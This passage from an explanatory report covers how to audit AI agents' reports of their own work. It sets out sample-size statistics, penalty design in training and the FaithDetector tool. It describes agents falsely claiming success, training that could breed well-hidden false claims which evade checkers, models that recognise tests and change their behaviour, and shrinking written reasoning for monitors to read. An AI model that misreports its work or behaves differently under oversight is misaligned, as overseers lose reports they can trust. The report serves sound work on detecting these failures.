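An auditor can also compare the report with a record that the agent can't read or change, such as the hidden copy of the expense folder or an outside service's log of incoming requests. If an agent reports sending 40 invoices and the invoicing service received 38, the report is wrong, whatever the agent's own log shows. This works on ordinary tasks, so the auditor doesn't have to set a trap. But the service's log can't show whether the agent checked the amounts before sending the invoices, or why it skipped two.

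### How many reports to check

Suppose 2% of a system's reports are seriously false, which is close to the 1.8% of public coding sessions in which Transluce found severe overselling. If the auditor checks 149 randomly chosen reports, the chance of seeing at least one false one is

1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.951.

If the auditor checks 300 reports and finds none seriously false, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of seriously false reports is about 1%. If the rate were 1%, a clean sample of that size would occur only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% of the time. When all the reports checked are clean, dividing 3 by their number gives a quick estimate of this bound.

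Detecting rarer failures takes much larger samples. In Transluce's own sessions, the rate of severe failures was 0.1%, so at that rate an auditor would need about 3,000 reports for the same 95% chance of seeing at least one.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every false report. If the auditor catches only half of them, 300 clean reports support an upper bound of about 2%. The figures also apply only to work like that in the sample. Three hundred runs on one expense folder show only how the system handles that folder, and a failure rate on impossible tasks isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. If 5% of a company's tasks are impossible and the agent gives a false report on 40% of those, these false reports add two percentage points to its overall rate.

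An auditor who accepts only systems with no false reports in the sample will often reject good ones. A system with a true false-report rate of 0.2% would produce at least one false report in a sample of 300 about 45% of the time. The auditor could allow one false report in 300, but the upper bound on the true rate would then rise to about 1.6%. To keep the bound at 1%, the auditor would have to check 473 reports.

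### How often to check during training

Audits can also change what a system learns, if the developer turns the results into penalties in training. Suppose a false claim of success gains 1 point when nobody catches it, an honest admission gains 0, and a false claim that the auditor catches costs 10. If the auditor checks a share *c* of reports and recognises every false one, a false claim is worth on average

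(1 − *c*) − 10*c* = 1 − 11*c*.

This is negative only if *c* is above 1/11, so the auditor has to check more than one report in eleven. If a check catches a false claim only half the time, the auditor has to check more than two in eleven. A penalty has no such effect on a deployed model that is no longer being trained.

The calculation assumes that all false claims are equally easy to catch. Suppose a check always exposes a crude false claim but exposes a well-hidden one only 5% of the time. Even if the auditor checks every report, a hidden false claim is still worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average, which is more than an admission is worth. Training would then replace crude lies with hidden ones, and the audit results would improve while the reports stayed false.

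Raising the penalty above 19 would make even the hidden claims unprofitable in this example. But a larger penalty also does more harm to honest agents whenever a checker wrongly accuses them.

### Checking claims against the log automatically

Checking hundreds of reports by hand is slow. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues presented FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare a coding agent's report with its log. The detector receives the full report and the relevant part of the log that precedes it, but not the user's later complaints or the agent's later admissions. It picks out the checkable claims, looks for the kinds of error the researchers had found in false reports, and labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with evidence.

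The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that they had labelled themselves. The baseline was the same model with a simple request to find any unfaithful claims. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

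Macro-F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score for each of the two labels, then averages the scores. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but users had to press a "Load more" button to see more items. FaithDetector caught this, but the baseline didn't. In another, an agent said an installation command had created a file. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates it, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked that the file existed.

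The experiment doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's procedure produced the improvement. The researchers also acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector.

FaithDetector's false alarms would matter if a developer penalized agents for flagged reports. The detector wrongly flagged 2.2% of faithful claims, and a report contained about six scored claims on average. If the errors are independent, an entirely faithful report with six scored claims has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. With a penalty of 10 points per flagged report, an honest agent would lose an average of about 1.3 points per report and could reduce that loss by making fewer claims. Yang and colleagues also warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.

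FaithDetector returns only two labels, but sometimes there isn't enough evidence in the log to settle a claim either way. The researchers left these claims out of the scoring, so the 93% doesn't apply to them. Such claims may be fairly common. In the separate collection of claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded or corrected, 56 of 395 (14%) couldn't be settled from the records.

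An auditor should count unverifiable reports separately. If the auditor finds no false reports in a sample of 300 but can't check 15 of them, the share of false reports in the sample could be anything from 0 to 5%. A report is also unverifiable if its only evidence is a log that the agent could edit.

A judge that trusts an agent's closing message is less reliable. Advani (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with programmatic checks of the outcome on two existing benchmarks, tau2-bench and AppWorld. Yang and colleagues cite its finding that language model judges can rely on superficial signs of completion, such as confident closing language. FaithDetector also reads this language, but it must cite evidence for each verdict.

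An auditor can test any judge for this weakness by taking a failed run, writing two closing messages with the same content, one confident and one plain, and seeing whether the verdict changes. The judge should also work in a new conversation, because models are lenient towards their own actions. A programmatic check of the outcome isn't affected by tone, but it can't catch a false statement about work that succeeded, such as a wrong count of the files changed.

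Some audits also rely on the agent's written reasoning, but this evidence may be disappearing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that developers typically have one AI monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. For example, Neely reports that in the institute's tests GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes.

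If agents write less reasoning, audit results could be distorted. Transluce's grounds for classing a session as severe included evidence of malicious intent in the transcript, which may appear only in the agent's written reasoning. With less reasoning to read, auditors will find fewer cases of this kind even if the reports are no more honest. Logs of commands and their outputs don't depend on how much reasoning the agent writes down.

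### When the system recognises the test

A system that can tell an audit from ordinary work may behave differently in the audit. Anthropic examined its own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

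A small experiment gives some idea of the size of this effect for Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an artificial environment that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

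On a wider set of these environments, Fable 5.2 gave false figures for numbers in its own code, although at first it seemed so honest that its few recorded cheats looked like grader mistakes. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in tests than in comparable real use. They looked at long tasks at OpenAI in which agents come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and have to decide how to respond. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted the rate in the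 opposite direction.

The two findings may be compatible, since the line that peralice added announced a test and also said that the test measured behaviour. This is only a guess, because the models and tasks differed too. Either way, the auditor can't correct for test recognition by assuming that the true failure rate is somewhat higher than the measured one.

The auditor can measure the effect by running each case in two versions, one of which states the purpose of the test. If the results differ, the pass rate depends on what the system is told about its situation, and the auditor shouldn't assume it applies to ordinary work. A drop from 34% to 7% is obvious with 100 runs of each version. The auditor needs about 860 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 2% to 0.5%.

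Auditors can also sample real sessions, as Transluce did partly to avoid the problem. They then have to work out the truth from whatever records exist, whereas in a constructed case they know the truth from the start. Using both methods makes sense, because a constructed case can test an obstacle that rarely comes up in real sessions.

### When the audit becomes a target

An audit also becomes less informative each time a developer uses it to choose or train a system. Suppose a developer has ten versions of an agent, each of which makes seriously false reports 2% of the time. If the developer audits 149 reports from each, any one version has about a 5% chance of a clean sample. The chance that at least one of the ten has a clean sample is

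1 − 0.951¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A developer who releases the version that passed has a certificate of honesty for an agent that is no more honest than the other nine, even if the developer trained none of them on the results. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested and count the false reports from all of them, or repeat the audit on the chosen version with new cases.

Training on the results makes the problem worse, because the system can learn the particular cases. An agent that has often seen folders with one missing receipt may report missing receipts perfectly and still hide a failed payment. The auditor can check for this by writing new cases with different obstacles. If the agent passes 98% of the old cases and 80% of the new ones, only the 80% figure is useful for deciding whether to accept it.

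The auditor should therefore keep some cases and their individual results hidden from the developer, and retire those cases once they have influenced a training decision. This is hardest when the developer audits its own models, since the same company writes the tests, sees the failures and trains the next version. Outside reviewers can help by examining the tests. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which Transluce staff would work at OpenAI's offices and assess how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
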